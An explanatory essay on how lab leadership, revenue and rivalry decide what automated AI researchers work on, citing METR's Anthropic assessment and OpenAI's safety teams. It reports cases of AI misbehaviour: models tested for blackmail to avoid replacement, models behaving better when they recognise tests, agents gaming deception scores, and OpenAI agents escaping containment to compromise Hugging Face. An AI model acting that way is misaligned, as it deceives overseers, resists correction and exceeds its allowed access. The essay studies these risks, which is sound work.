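# How the leading AI lab's priorities decide what automated researchers work on

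## What a lab decides when its research is automated

An automated researcher is an AI agent that carries out research steps, such as proposing, running and interpreting experiments, with little human help. Labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, are giving these agents a growing share of their research. Each lab has to decide what its agents work on. A lab's allocation is how it divides compute (computing power), staff and agents among uses, and among problems within each use.

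A lab divides its automated research between capability research, which is meant to make AI systems more able, and safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. Researchers dispute where the boundary lies, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and easier to sell. The lab can also assign automated researchers to governance and strategy questions about who should control advanced AI, under what rules, how fast companies should build it, and what society should prepare for.

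### What the agents do

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes two overlapping jobs in human AI research. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and decide which experiments get compute. Research engineers write the code, watch runs for crashes, fix bugs, and build the datasets and simulated environments used to train models. At the time of the workshop, AI systems helped most with the engineering.

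AI models have since begun to run experiments themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company runs on each new Claude model. The model receives code that trains a small AI system. Its task is to speed the code up as much as it can, and the faster version must still pass tests that its results are correct. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. A Claude model from May 2025 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. By May 2026, Claude was also writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase.

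In all of this, a person supplied the goal and the test of success. In an April 2026 safety project, Claude agents designed every experiment, but people still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that by August Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, doing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervised, and that it did none of the work with full autonomy.

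### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A lab can hand much of its work to AI without moving much faster. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, investigated how much faster Anthropic was moving. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR was close to being an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access close to an employee's. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

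METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published on 5 November. Its main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

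The estimate varies considerably with the method, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR settled on about twice the old pace, for well-specified tasks only, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

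METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It also reported that AI working fully on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

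Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." They included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and the analysis of bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets the loss of the bottleneck analysis, which would have helped outsiders judge whether Anthropic is shorter of compute or of people. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capability and safety work. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so it could estimate how fast the lab was progressing but not how the lab was dividing its effort.

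Anthropic's own estimates give some support for the doubled pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that the company wrote in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It called a higher figure plausible but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. Both estimates draw on one company's data, so they are not independent. Still, they make it likely that Anthropic has entered a capabilities surge, a period in which AI-assisted research makes AI systems improve much faster than before.

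### What stays scarce

Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than a doubling of labour, because research also needs compute to run experiments on. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a simple model of the relation, in which the speed of algorithmic progress is

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Here labour means how fast the staff work, and both quantities are multiples of their old level. If AI lets the staff work 4 times as fast while compute stays the same, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast. But Redwood estimates that better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress, with larger training runs supplying the rest. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. For overall progress to be twice as fast, the staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast.

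The exponents are guesses. Redwood also finds 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and with those values the gain from fourfold labour ranges from about 1.3 to 2.1. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives labour and compute equal weight and adds that ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that staff are sped up perhaps 10 times, close to the roughly 12 times that Anthropic employees informally report.

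In the model, when labour rises fourfold, an extra hour on a chip yields about 2.15 times as much research as before, so each use of compute displaces more valuable work than it used to. A lab that once turned down a project because nobody was free to do it now turns it down because the chips are busy, or never considers it because nobody with authority has asked for it. Anthropic similarly reports that, for its own staff, writing the code and running the experiment "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses compute.

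Human judgement is the other scarce input. If agents produce code and results faster than people can review them, review limits the pace of research. Some of that judgement may pass to the agents as well. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude model compare each suggested next step with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 suggested the better step 51 percent of the time, and the best model of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. This was a low bar, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when people went astray, but the models clearly improved. Even a model that picks good experiments still works towards a goal that somebody gave it, and the lab's managers decide whose goals get agents and chips.

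### Four decisions and two questions

A lab makes four decisions when it allocates automated research: how to split compute between customers and research, how to split research between capability and safety, which safety problems to work on, and how to turn each problem into a task with a measure of success. The shares multiply, so if research gets half of the lab's compute, safety gets a twentieth of that, and one problem gets a tenth of the safety compute, that problem gets 0.25% of the total.

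Some of a lab's questions are technical, such as whether a training method reduces deception. A lab can train one copy of a model with the method and one without, and count how often each makes false statements about things it can be shown to know. This is a scorable problem, meaning that people can measure progress on it automatically with a number they trust. Other questions are strategic, such as whether the lab should use a model internally before outsiders test it. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before the public release, so labs are already answering this question in practice, whether or not anyone has studied it.

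A lab splits its computing power between research and development, called research compute, and serving customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented example of a lab that spends 66 percent of its compute on capability research at full speed. When the lab slows down, that share falls to 20 percent and customers get 51 percent. Moving compute this way is one form of pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains. In September 2026, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

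The deception question needs chips for two training runs and many test conversations, so a lab without enough servers for its product can easily put it off. The question about internal use needs hardly any compute. The greater risk there is that a product launch takes up the time of the people who would have to weigh the answer.

**Capability or safety.** EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week of July 2026. The deception question has a fair chance of being included in such a budget. It is recognisably safety research, and a lab might even fund it as capability research, since customers dislike models that deceive them. Answering the strategic question doesn't improve a model or test a safety technique, so it may fall under neither budget unless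 the lab has set aside staff and agents for governance and strategy questions.

The lab has to choose which safety problems to work on. Deception competes with misuse, the monitoring of agents, the security of the lab's own systems and much else. The lab can also study only the part of deception that matters for the next release, such as whether a method reduces false answers to customers, and consider the whole problem covered. In a capabilities surge, it matters more whether the method would still work on a far more capable model, but the lab has no such model to test yet.

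A lab's self-interest complicates the strategic question. Its newest model may also be its best automated researcher, so a finding that outsiders should test the model before the lab uses it would delay much of the lab's other work. Toner and colleagues expect competitive pressure to drive labs to automate as fast as they can, even where developers dislike the effects.

The lab might turn the problem of deception into a task by telling its agents to reduce the share of false statements a model makes in a fixed set of test conversations. The agents may do so quickly, but some of their methods may work by teaching the model to recognise the tests. The lab would then have a better score without knowing whether those methods reduce deception.

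Nobody has a comparable number for the strategic question. Agents could use very little compute to list the ways internal use might go wrong, look up how other industries test products before using them, and estimate the cost of a month's delay. Experienced people would then have to read the results and argue about them. A lab short of such people may instead ask something it can score, such as whether the model passes the lab's own checks, which assumes that outsiders need not come first.

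### Why one lab's choices could matter so much

When several labs have similarly capable AI, one may take up a question that another drops. That safeguard weakens if one company gets far ahead. The leading lab is the company whose AI systems, including unreleased ones, are ahead of all others at a given time, so it has the best automated researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can do all of AI research, a lab could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software might then produce dramatically more advanced systems within months, without any new hardware. They think labs could plausibly work around two obstacles, the limited compute for experiments and the months that each training run takes.

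If they are right, a lead of a few months could determine which safety and governance work gets done before very capable systems arrive. Universities, governments and rival labs would have weaker models, and Toner and colleagues warn that faster research may widen the gap between what the public can use and what exists inside the companies. This is all unsettled, and participants in their workshop split between those who expected rapid progress towards high degrees of automation and those who expected a plateau much earlier. METR compared Anthropic mainly with Anthropic's own past, so rival labs may have sped up just as much.

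There are three main views of what would drive the leading lab's choices. One is that automated researchers would work on whatever the lab's leaders and staff believe is important. Another is that the need for revenue and competition with other labs would leave leaders and staff little room to act on their own priorities. The third is that automated researchers would first work on problems where the lab can grade their work automatically, because they make the fastest visible progress on those.

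## The view that leaders and staff set the agenda

A lab's leaders decide how to divide its compute, and its staff make most of the choices within each share. On this view, these people's beliefs are the main reason that one problem gets automated researchers and another gets none. Two labs with the same chips, models and income would then study different things if their leaders disagreed about what could go wrong. One would predict the leading lab's agenda by looking at who runs it and whom it has hired.

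### How beliefs reach the agents

Executives help set the agenda because chips are scarce and someone has to turn down requests for them. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, but senior managers could refuse.

Team leads then choose problems. Suppose two leads at the same lab each get 100 agents for safety research. One thinks criminals' use of AI is the main danger, and has the agents write harmful requests and count how many the model answers. The other worries that models will sabotage their makers' work, and has the agents plant flaws in code and count how many a monitoring system catches. Either lead could report good progress without learning anything about the other's problem.

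Hiring reinforces these choices. People tend to join companies whose aims they share, and managers tend to recruit people who find their plans sensible. Chang (2026) reports in *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* that several former OpenAI employees had moved to Anthropic by July 2026. If the people who care about a problem gather at one company, nobody may be left at the others to propose working on it.

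Agents take on this agenda through their instructions. For example, Anthropic's staff chose the problem and the rubric for the April 2026 safety project. Agents may also read a team's shared documents before they start and add their results when they finish, so later agents start from earlier findings. A problem the team left out at the start can then stay off the agenda for a long time.

An automated researcher may also pick up its lab's beliefs during training. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Claude's constitution, a document that describes the values and behaviour it wants from them. A model trained this way may bring its maker's assumptions to a research task even when the prompt doesn't mention them, though it is unclear how much this affects the experiments it proposes.

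### How much safety work leaders allow

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tries to work out what safety staff could do with very little support. He distinguishes several levels of resources and commitment. The most careful developer would want a strong argument that its system is safe before using it. A reasonable developer in a great rush would do less, and an unreasonable one in a rush would put little effort into safety. A developer in an existential war would accept far more risk.

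The essay is mostly about the unreasonable developer. Ten people at the company are very worried that AI systems will act against human intentions. The company talks about AI risk in general but doesn't take this risk seriously. The ten can start projects without much permission, as staff at start-ups often can, but they have little political capital. Their measures must use few resources and not slow anyone else down, or the company will reverse them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's compute.

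Commenters on the essay disputed that number. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, a team of ten is 1 percent of them and might expect 1 percent of the compute. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher argued that some of the team's requests, such as monitoring how staff use AI internally, would look reasonable to almost anyone. Another, Rohin, lowered the 1 percent to about 0.3 percent, because the team would need less compute than capability researchers and the company would value its work less. Rohin still thought the team could do useful safety research with that much, but saw a bigger problem in that almost every useful safety measure disrupts someone else's work.

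Redwood's model of research speed, in which output is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, gives a rough estimate of how much a team's compute budget matters. Redwood meant the model for algorithmic progress, and safety research may behave differently. If the model does apply, a team whose share of compute falls from 3 percent to 0.3 percent keeps about 35 percent of its output, since 0.1^0.45 is about 0.35. If agents also multiply the team's labour by ten, its output is about 1.26 times the original. Automated researchers could therefore make up for a very small compute budget, provided the team has problems on which extra labour helps.

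Ryan Greenblatt, with whom Shlegeris developed many of these ideas, also matched plans to degrees of support in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In both cases, leaders' attitudes determine the amount of safety work. Researchers made up these scenarios for planning, so OpenAI's history is better evidence than the scenarios, which can't show that real labs work this way.

### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

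In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team's goal was to find ways, within four years, to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and then run it with vast amounts of compute. This was an early promise about what automated researchers would work on.

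For this work OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It expected many teams to contribute, so Superalignment wouldn't necessarily get all of that compute. The promise also counted only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company's total was likely to grow.

The wording would have let OpenAI keep its promise while spending only a few percent of its compute on safety. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total doubled every year, to 200, 400 and 800. It would have 1,500 units over the four years. If safety got 20 units every year, its share would be 5.3 percent of the total, and if it got 5 units every year, its share would be 1.3 percent.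 If compute tripled every year instead, those shares would fall to 2 percent and 0.5 percent.

About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Kahn reported that the team received a much smaller amount in the regular quarterly budget and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was also involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. His sources were anonymous, and the company had told staff that they could lose their shares if they criticised it after leaving.

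The team did publish some research, including experiments released in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left, and wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

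In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said that the team's trouble in getting compute then grew worse, and sources told Kahn that it had lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. This is the most useful evidence for the first view, because it suggests that a large part of a research programme depended on one person's position in the company. One source disagreed and said that the problems had been there from the start, which would mean that even a co-founder who believed in the work couldn't get it the compute.

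Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike with a different idea of how to do safety research. They wanted to closely test the models OpenAI was building, with "a very tight feedback loop", and put much less emphasis on theoretical ways to make future models safe. They may have had good scientific reasons for this, but it also suited a company about to release more products, and their statement alone can't show which mattered more.

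### What happened to the later teams

OpenAI said it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research arm so that they would not work in isolation. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, takes this defence seriously while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may find it easier to influence the training. But a separate team has its own budget and list of problems, so cuts to either are easier to notice.

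OpenAI also had a team called AGI Readiness. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as a person across most tasks. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the team studied the risks of such AI and was particularly concerned that a few companies might control too much of it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). OpenAI paid staff to work on this governance question until it decided to dissolve the team at the end of 2024. The company let the members look for other jobs there, but Campbell saw no chance to do the same work and left.

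Campbell was a witness for Musk, who accuses OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its mission. At least one date in the account also looks wrong. According to The Mendocino Voice, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that Superalignment would close too, but Kahn had reported its end in May 2024. The date doesn't affect the main point, which is that Campbell had seen OpenAI focus less on research and more on products, and knew of nowhere else in the company to work on the team's questions.

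A third, smaller team was OpenAI's mission alignment team, which the company created in September 2024 to promote its stated aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later transferred all seven members to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". Seven salaries cost a company like OpenAI very little, so a shortage of compute is unlikely to explain this decision.

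In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety staff. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, writes that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research lead.

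The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. OpenAI denied it. Both accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for particular dangers, such as biological risk and cyberattacks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI said that they all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Constantin notes that no single team now had a view of all the dangers. A danger that falls between two subjects, or outside all of them, might be harder to get onto anyone's agenda.

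The people with the authority to choose research problems at OpenAI changed repeatedly, but this does not mean that the company stopped studying alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI argued at the time that frontier labs were especially well placed to do the alignment research that needs advanced models and a lot of compute.

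### Model welfare at Anthropic and Microsoft

The clearest difference between two companies' leaders in late 2026 was over model welfare: whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, and how companies should treat them if they do. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was unsure whether Claude was a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, but thought "the issue is live enough to warrant caution." It also referred to its continuing work on model welfare.

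Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, takes the opposite view in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), arguing that AI systems have no feelings or consciousness and that it is dangerous to train them as though they might. He argues that a model that learns it may deserve rights could act as though it were entitled to them, and people might then be unable to control it. EconoTimes reports in *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) that by December he had said Microsoft would not adopt similar measures and that he would oppose them as long as he held the post.

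This supports the first view better than OpenAI's pledge does, because money explains so little of it. Research on whether a model can suffer won't obviously bring in customers or help a company overtake a rival. A reputation for care might help Anthropic recruit, but Microsoft could seek the same benefit and doesn't. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders think the question is open and Microsoft's AI chief doesn't.

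The comparison has limits. Suleyman was rejecting welfare measures in training, which isn't quite the same as forbidding staff to study the subject. Microsoft is also a very different company from Anthropic, so two cases can't isolate the effect of one belief.

A lab could test part of Suleyman's argument by training one copy of a model on documents that treat its moral status as uncertain and another copy without them, then comparing how often each resists correction or shutdown. Anthropic has more reason to run this test than Microsoft, because Anthropic already trains models on such documents and Microsoft has decided not to. Leaders' beliefs may therefore also affect which labs look for evidence against those beliefs.

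If Anthropic had the best automated researchers, it could assign thousands of them to model welfare, whereas Microsoft in the same position might assign none. The agents might not correct this omission, since a model trained to treat its moral status as settled would be unlikely to suggest the topic.

### Teams that choose their own problems

People well below the chief executive make many of these choices. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, have recently changed their minds about which problems to work on. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the interpretability team he leads at Google DeepMind had adopted what he called a more pragmatic vision. The team would work on tasks that stood in for important safety problems and that researchers could test on today's models.

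Nanda found work by Anthropic's interpretability team, along with other case studies, influential in deciding how to approach the field. The team had studied evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The team's result helped to change the agenda at another lab, and the reasons Nanda gave were about what makes research useful. But a lab could also prefer tasks with testable results because they are easy to measure, so the case fits the third view as well as the first.

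Sometimes staff choose an experiment for its effect on people outside the lab. Anthropic tested whether models would blackmail somebody in a fictional office to avoid being replaced. A member of its alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose was to have something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The team wanted to persuade people who had never thought about the risk. An automated researcher told only to find the most informative experiment might have chosen a less dramatic one.

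This is close to the first thing Shlegeris would have the ten insiders do, which is to build concrete evidence of risk so that others in the company take the risk more seriously. Staff can thus affect later allocation through their results, even if they have no say over the budget. This approach won't work if a company stops such research or keeps the results private, as one commenter on Shlegeris's essay feared an irresponsible developer would.

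### Protest and resignation

Staff can also pressure leaders directly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees rebelled, the company took him back, and several of the directors involved stepped down. So staff who act together can overrule even a board. However, they used that power to restore a chief executive, and the result was bad for Superalignment, whose main sponsor had voted for the dismissal. Campbell also expressed concern in testimony that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

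Staff have resigned more often than they have revolted. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI by that August, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo had quit in April after losing trust that its leaders could handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. The departures drew attention to OpenAI's safety work, and Leike's posts made that work's compute problems public. But the departures also removed many of the people most likely to ask for compute for safety.

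Staff leave for different reasons, which makes resignations hard to interpret. In the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, one participant who had talked to many former lab employees said that most had found their jobs very unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Another counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former employee replied that distrust of the leadership had been a significant factor in leaving, but the company's safety policies had not. None of them described a resignation that led a lab to give a problem more staff or chips.

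Shlegeris thinks that ten concerned employees are far better than none, which is a reason for some of them to stay. How much they could do depends on whether the company still needs them. One commenter imagined a lab that automates so much of its work that a small trusted group can run the most important project in secret. Threats to resign would then have little effect, because agents could take over the work. The few employees who remained would have more influence than any researcher has today, while everyone else would have almost none.

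### When values become expensive

One objection to this view is that what leaders say they value predicts little about how they allocate resources once they have to give something up for it. OpenAI's leaders said in 2023 that controlling superintelligent AI was one of the most important technical problems in the world. Less than a year later, they had refused requests for chips from the team working on the problem and closed the team down.

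Defenders of the first view can answer that the announcement was the wrong evidence. Sutskever and Leike wrote it, but what counted were the beliefs of the other executives, who controlled the chips. This reply is fair, but it can easily become circular. If a lab's spending is the only evidence of what its leaders believe, their beliefs will always appear to explain the spending. A useful prediction has to rest on something known beforehand, such as whose requests the lab has refused, who can delay a product, and whether the chief executive supports the safety lead.

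A project's chances also depend on how much compute it needs. The Superalignment team wanted a large amount of compute that other teams also wanted, and it lost out. Anthropic's work on model welfare, which probably takes much less from other teams, has survived. Automation makes this difference more important. Agents need little compute to study a question such as concentrated power, so a willing team lead may be able to start such a project without asking an executive for much. The project's small compute needs won't help if nobody in the lab cares about the question.

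Leaders' beliefs are therefore most likely to decide which inexpensive questions a lab studies. For expensive questions, the test is whether a different chief executive, facing the same investors and competitors, would have given Superalignment its chips. If almost any executive would have refused, replacing the people in charge would do little for the most expensive research.

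## The view that revenue and rivalry set the agenda

On this view, almost any chief executive would have refused the Superalignment team its chips. A lab needs revenue and investment to buy computing power, and it needs models as good as its rivals' to attract either. A leader who spends heavily on research with no commercial return will soon have less to spend on anything. Leaders' beliefs matter only for choices too small to affect the company's position. One would predict the leading lab's agenda by looking at what its customers complain about and how close its nearest rival is.

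Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave much the same account when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

### Customers and researchers want the same chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the example of a lab that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. To double the safety share, the lab must take 5 percentage points from one of the other two. Taking them from customers reduces revenue at once, while taking them from capability research delays the next model. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and its statement that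 demand has historically exceeded capacity.

A commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk disagreed, saying that each research team at a top lab has a compute budget fixed in advance and queues enough experiments to use all of it, so a busy day for the product doesn't take chips away from researchers. But the three uses would still compete when the lab sets those budgets, which OpenAI did every quarter.

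When chips are scarce, a lab has a strong reason to choose the work that pays back soonest. Suppose two projects each need 100 chips. One makes the model cheaper to run and earns enough within three months to pay for 130 chips. The other studies how future models might sabotage their makers' work, and would produce results in two years that the lab values as much as 400 chips. If the lab could keep reinvesting at the same rate, the quick project would turn 100 chips into about 816 over those two years (100 × 1.3^8). The lab would run out of opportunities that good well before then, but even half that growth would beat the slow project.

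Commercial pressure favours making money first and doing safety research later. A lab could argue for this order because it would then have far more chips for the research, but dangerous models may arrive before the research is done. In Gan's model, safety knowledge acquired early reduces the danger at every later stage, so in the main example a lab should give safety research more compute relative to customers at the start than at the end.

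Most of the competition for chips comes from uses other than serving customers. According to Gan, one leading developer's 2026 accounts show that at most 27 percent of its compute spending went to serving paying customers. Rivalry explains this split better than current revenue does, since a lab that cared only about this year's income would sell more of its compute.

### The race model

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this rivalry. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being the first to build artificial general intelligence, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe but slows the firm down. The first firm gets an enormous prize, and a catastrophe hurts everybody, whichever firm causes it. In equilibrium, no firm can do better by changing its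 own split while the others keep theirs.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why two firms might both choose speed. The prize is worth 100, and each firm loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. A cautious firm spends 30 percent of its resources on speed and the rest on safety, and a fast firm spends 90 percent on speed. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the spending on speed, so a fast firm beats a cautious one 75 percent of the time. The winner's system has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner was cautious and a 10 percent chance if it was fast. The winner collects the prize only if there is no catastrophe.

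| A firm's average payoff | Rival is cautious | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is cautious | 47 | 16.5 |
| Firm is fast | 59.5 | 35 |

For example, a fast firm with a cautious rival wins safely 67.5 percent of the time. The overall risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, so its payoff is 67.5 − 8, or 59.5. Each firm gains by being fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore end up with 35, when they could have had 47 each if both had been cautious, and the risk of catastrophe is five times as high as it would have been.

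Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mainly find that more firms make the race more dangerous. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts a larger share of them into speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though the winner's expected payoff is negative. Suppose that the two firms in the example can't get the risk of catastrophe below 60 percent. Winning is then worth 40 − 60, or −20. A firm that stays in the race has an even chance of the prize, so it can expect 20 − 60, or −40. A firm that drops out alone gets −60, because its rival will build the system anyway. Both firms therefore stay in, although both would be better off if neither built it.

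The firms in the model's example have only two options, but real firms can slow down by degrees. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. The economists also think that giving each firm more resources may improve safety where there are few competitors. Automated researchers are in effect extra resources, so whether they lead to more safety research may depend on how many labs are competing.

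The model has one kind of safety spending and lets each firm choose only once. It can help explain why safety gets a small share, but not why a lab studies one safety problem and ignores another.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much difference rivalry could make. In its scenario, three labs that have AI capable of automating machine-learning engineering race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of compute they use for capability research would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Requiring each lab to use 25 percent of its compute for safety while the race continued would lower that chance only to 53.6 percent. If just one lab slowed to the pace set by the common limit, its rivals would also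 slow, but not to that pace.

These figures come from a scenario, and Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows how strong rivalry would have to be for labs to devote that much compute to capability, but it can't show that rivalry is the reason they do.

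In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. One player's caution could therefore also encourage the other's. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can lead firms to deploy too early, but that a firm may also wait in order to learn from its rivals' experiments.

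### Which safety problems pay for themselves

Even under competition, a lab has a commercial reason to work on a safety problem if a failure would soon cost that lab itself money. Reliability easily meets this condition, because a customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files may switch to another company. So does work on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, since a successful one can embarrass the lab and worry its business customers.

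A lab driven by revenue and rivalry would also work on filters against misuse, provided that they don't burden its operations too much. Anthropic developed classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It found the burden on its operations reasonable, and some other companies have added similar filters. A lab could assign thousands of automated researchers to problems like these without anyone there caring much about long-term risk.

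On this view, a lab has little commercial reason to have automated researchers study failures that appear only in far more capable systems. No customer has such a system yet, so none can complain about these failures. If one caused a catastrophe, rival labs would suffer too, and each lab has reason to count only its own share of the harm. If a lab published a solution, competitors could use it for free.

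A lab that pays for research and finds a reason to delay will also lose sales if it acts on the finding. The delay might be fairly short. In Gan's model, total compute keeps growing, so a lab that cuts capability research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute finishes only about four months later, after 22.1 months instead of 18. But four months could be enough to lose the race, so a lab that expects such a finding has a reason not to look for it.

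A problem can suddenly become commercially important. In August 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI then paused parts of its work on new models. Containing agents, previously a problem for specialists, was now delaying the company's main product.

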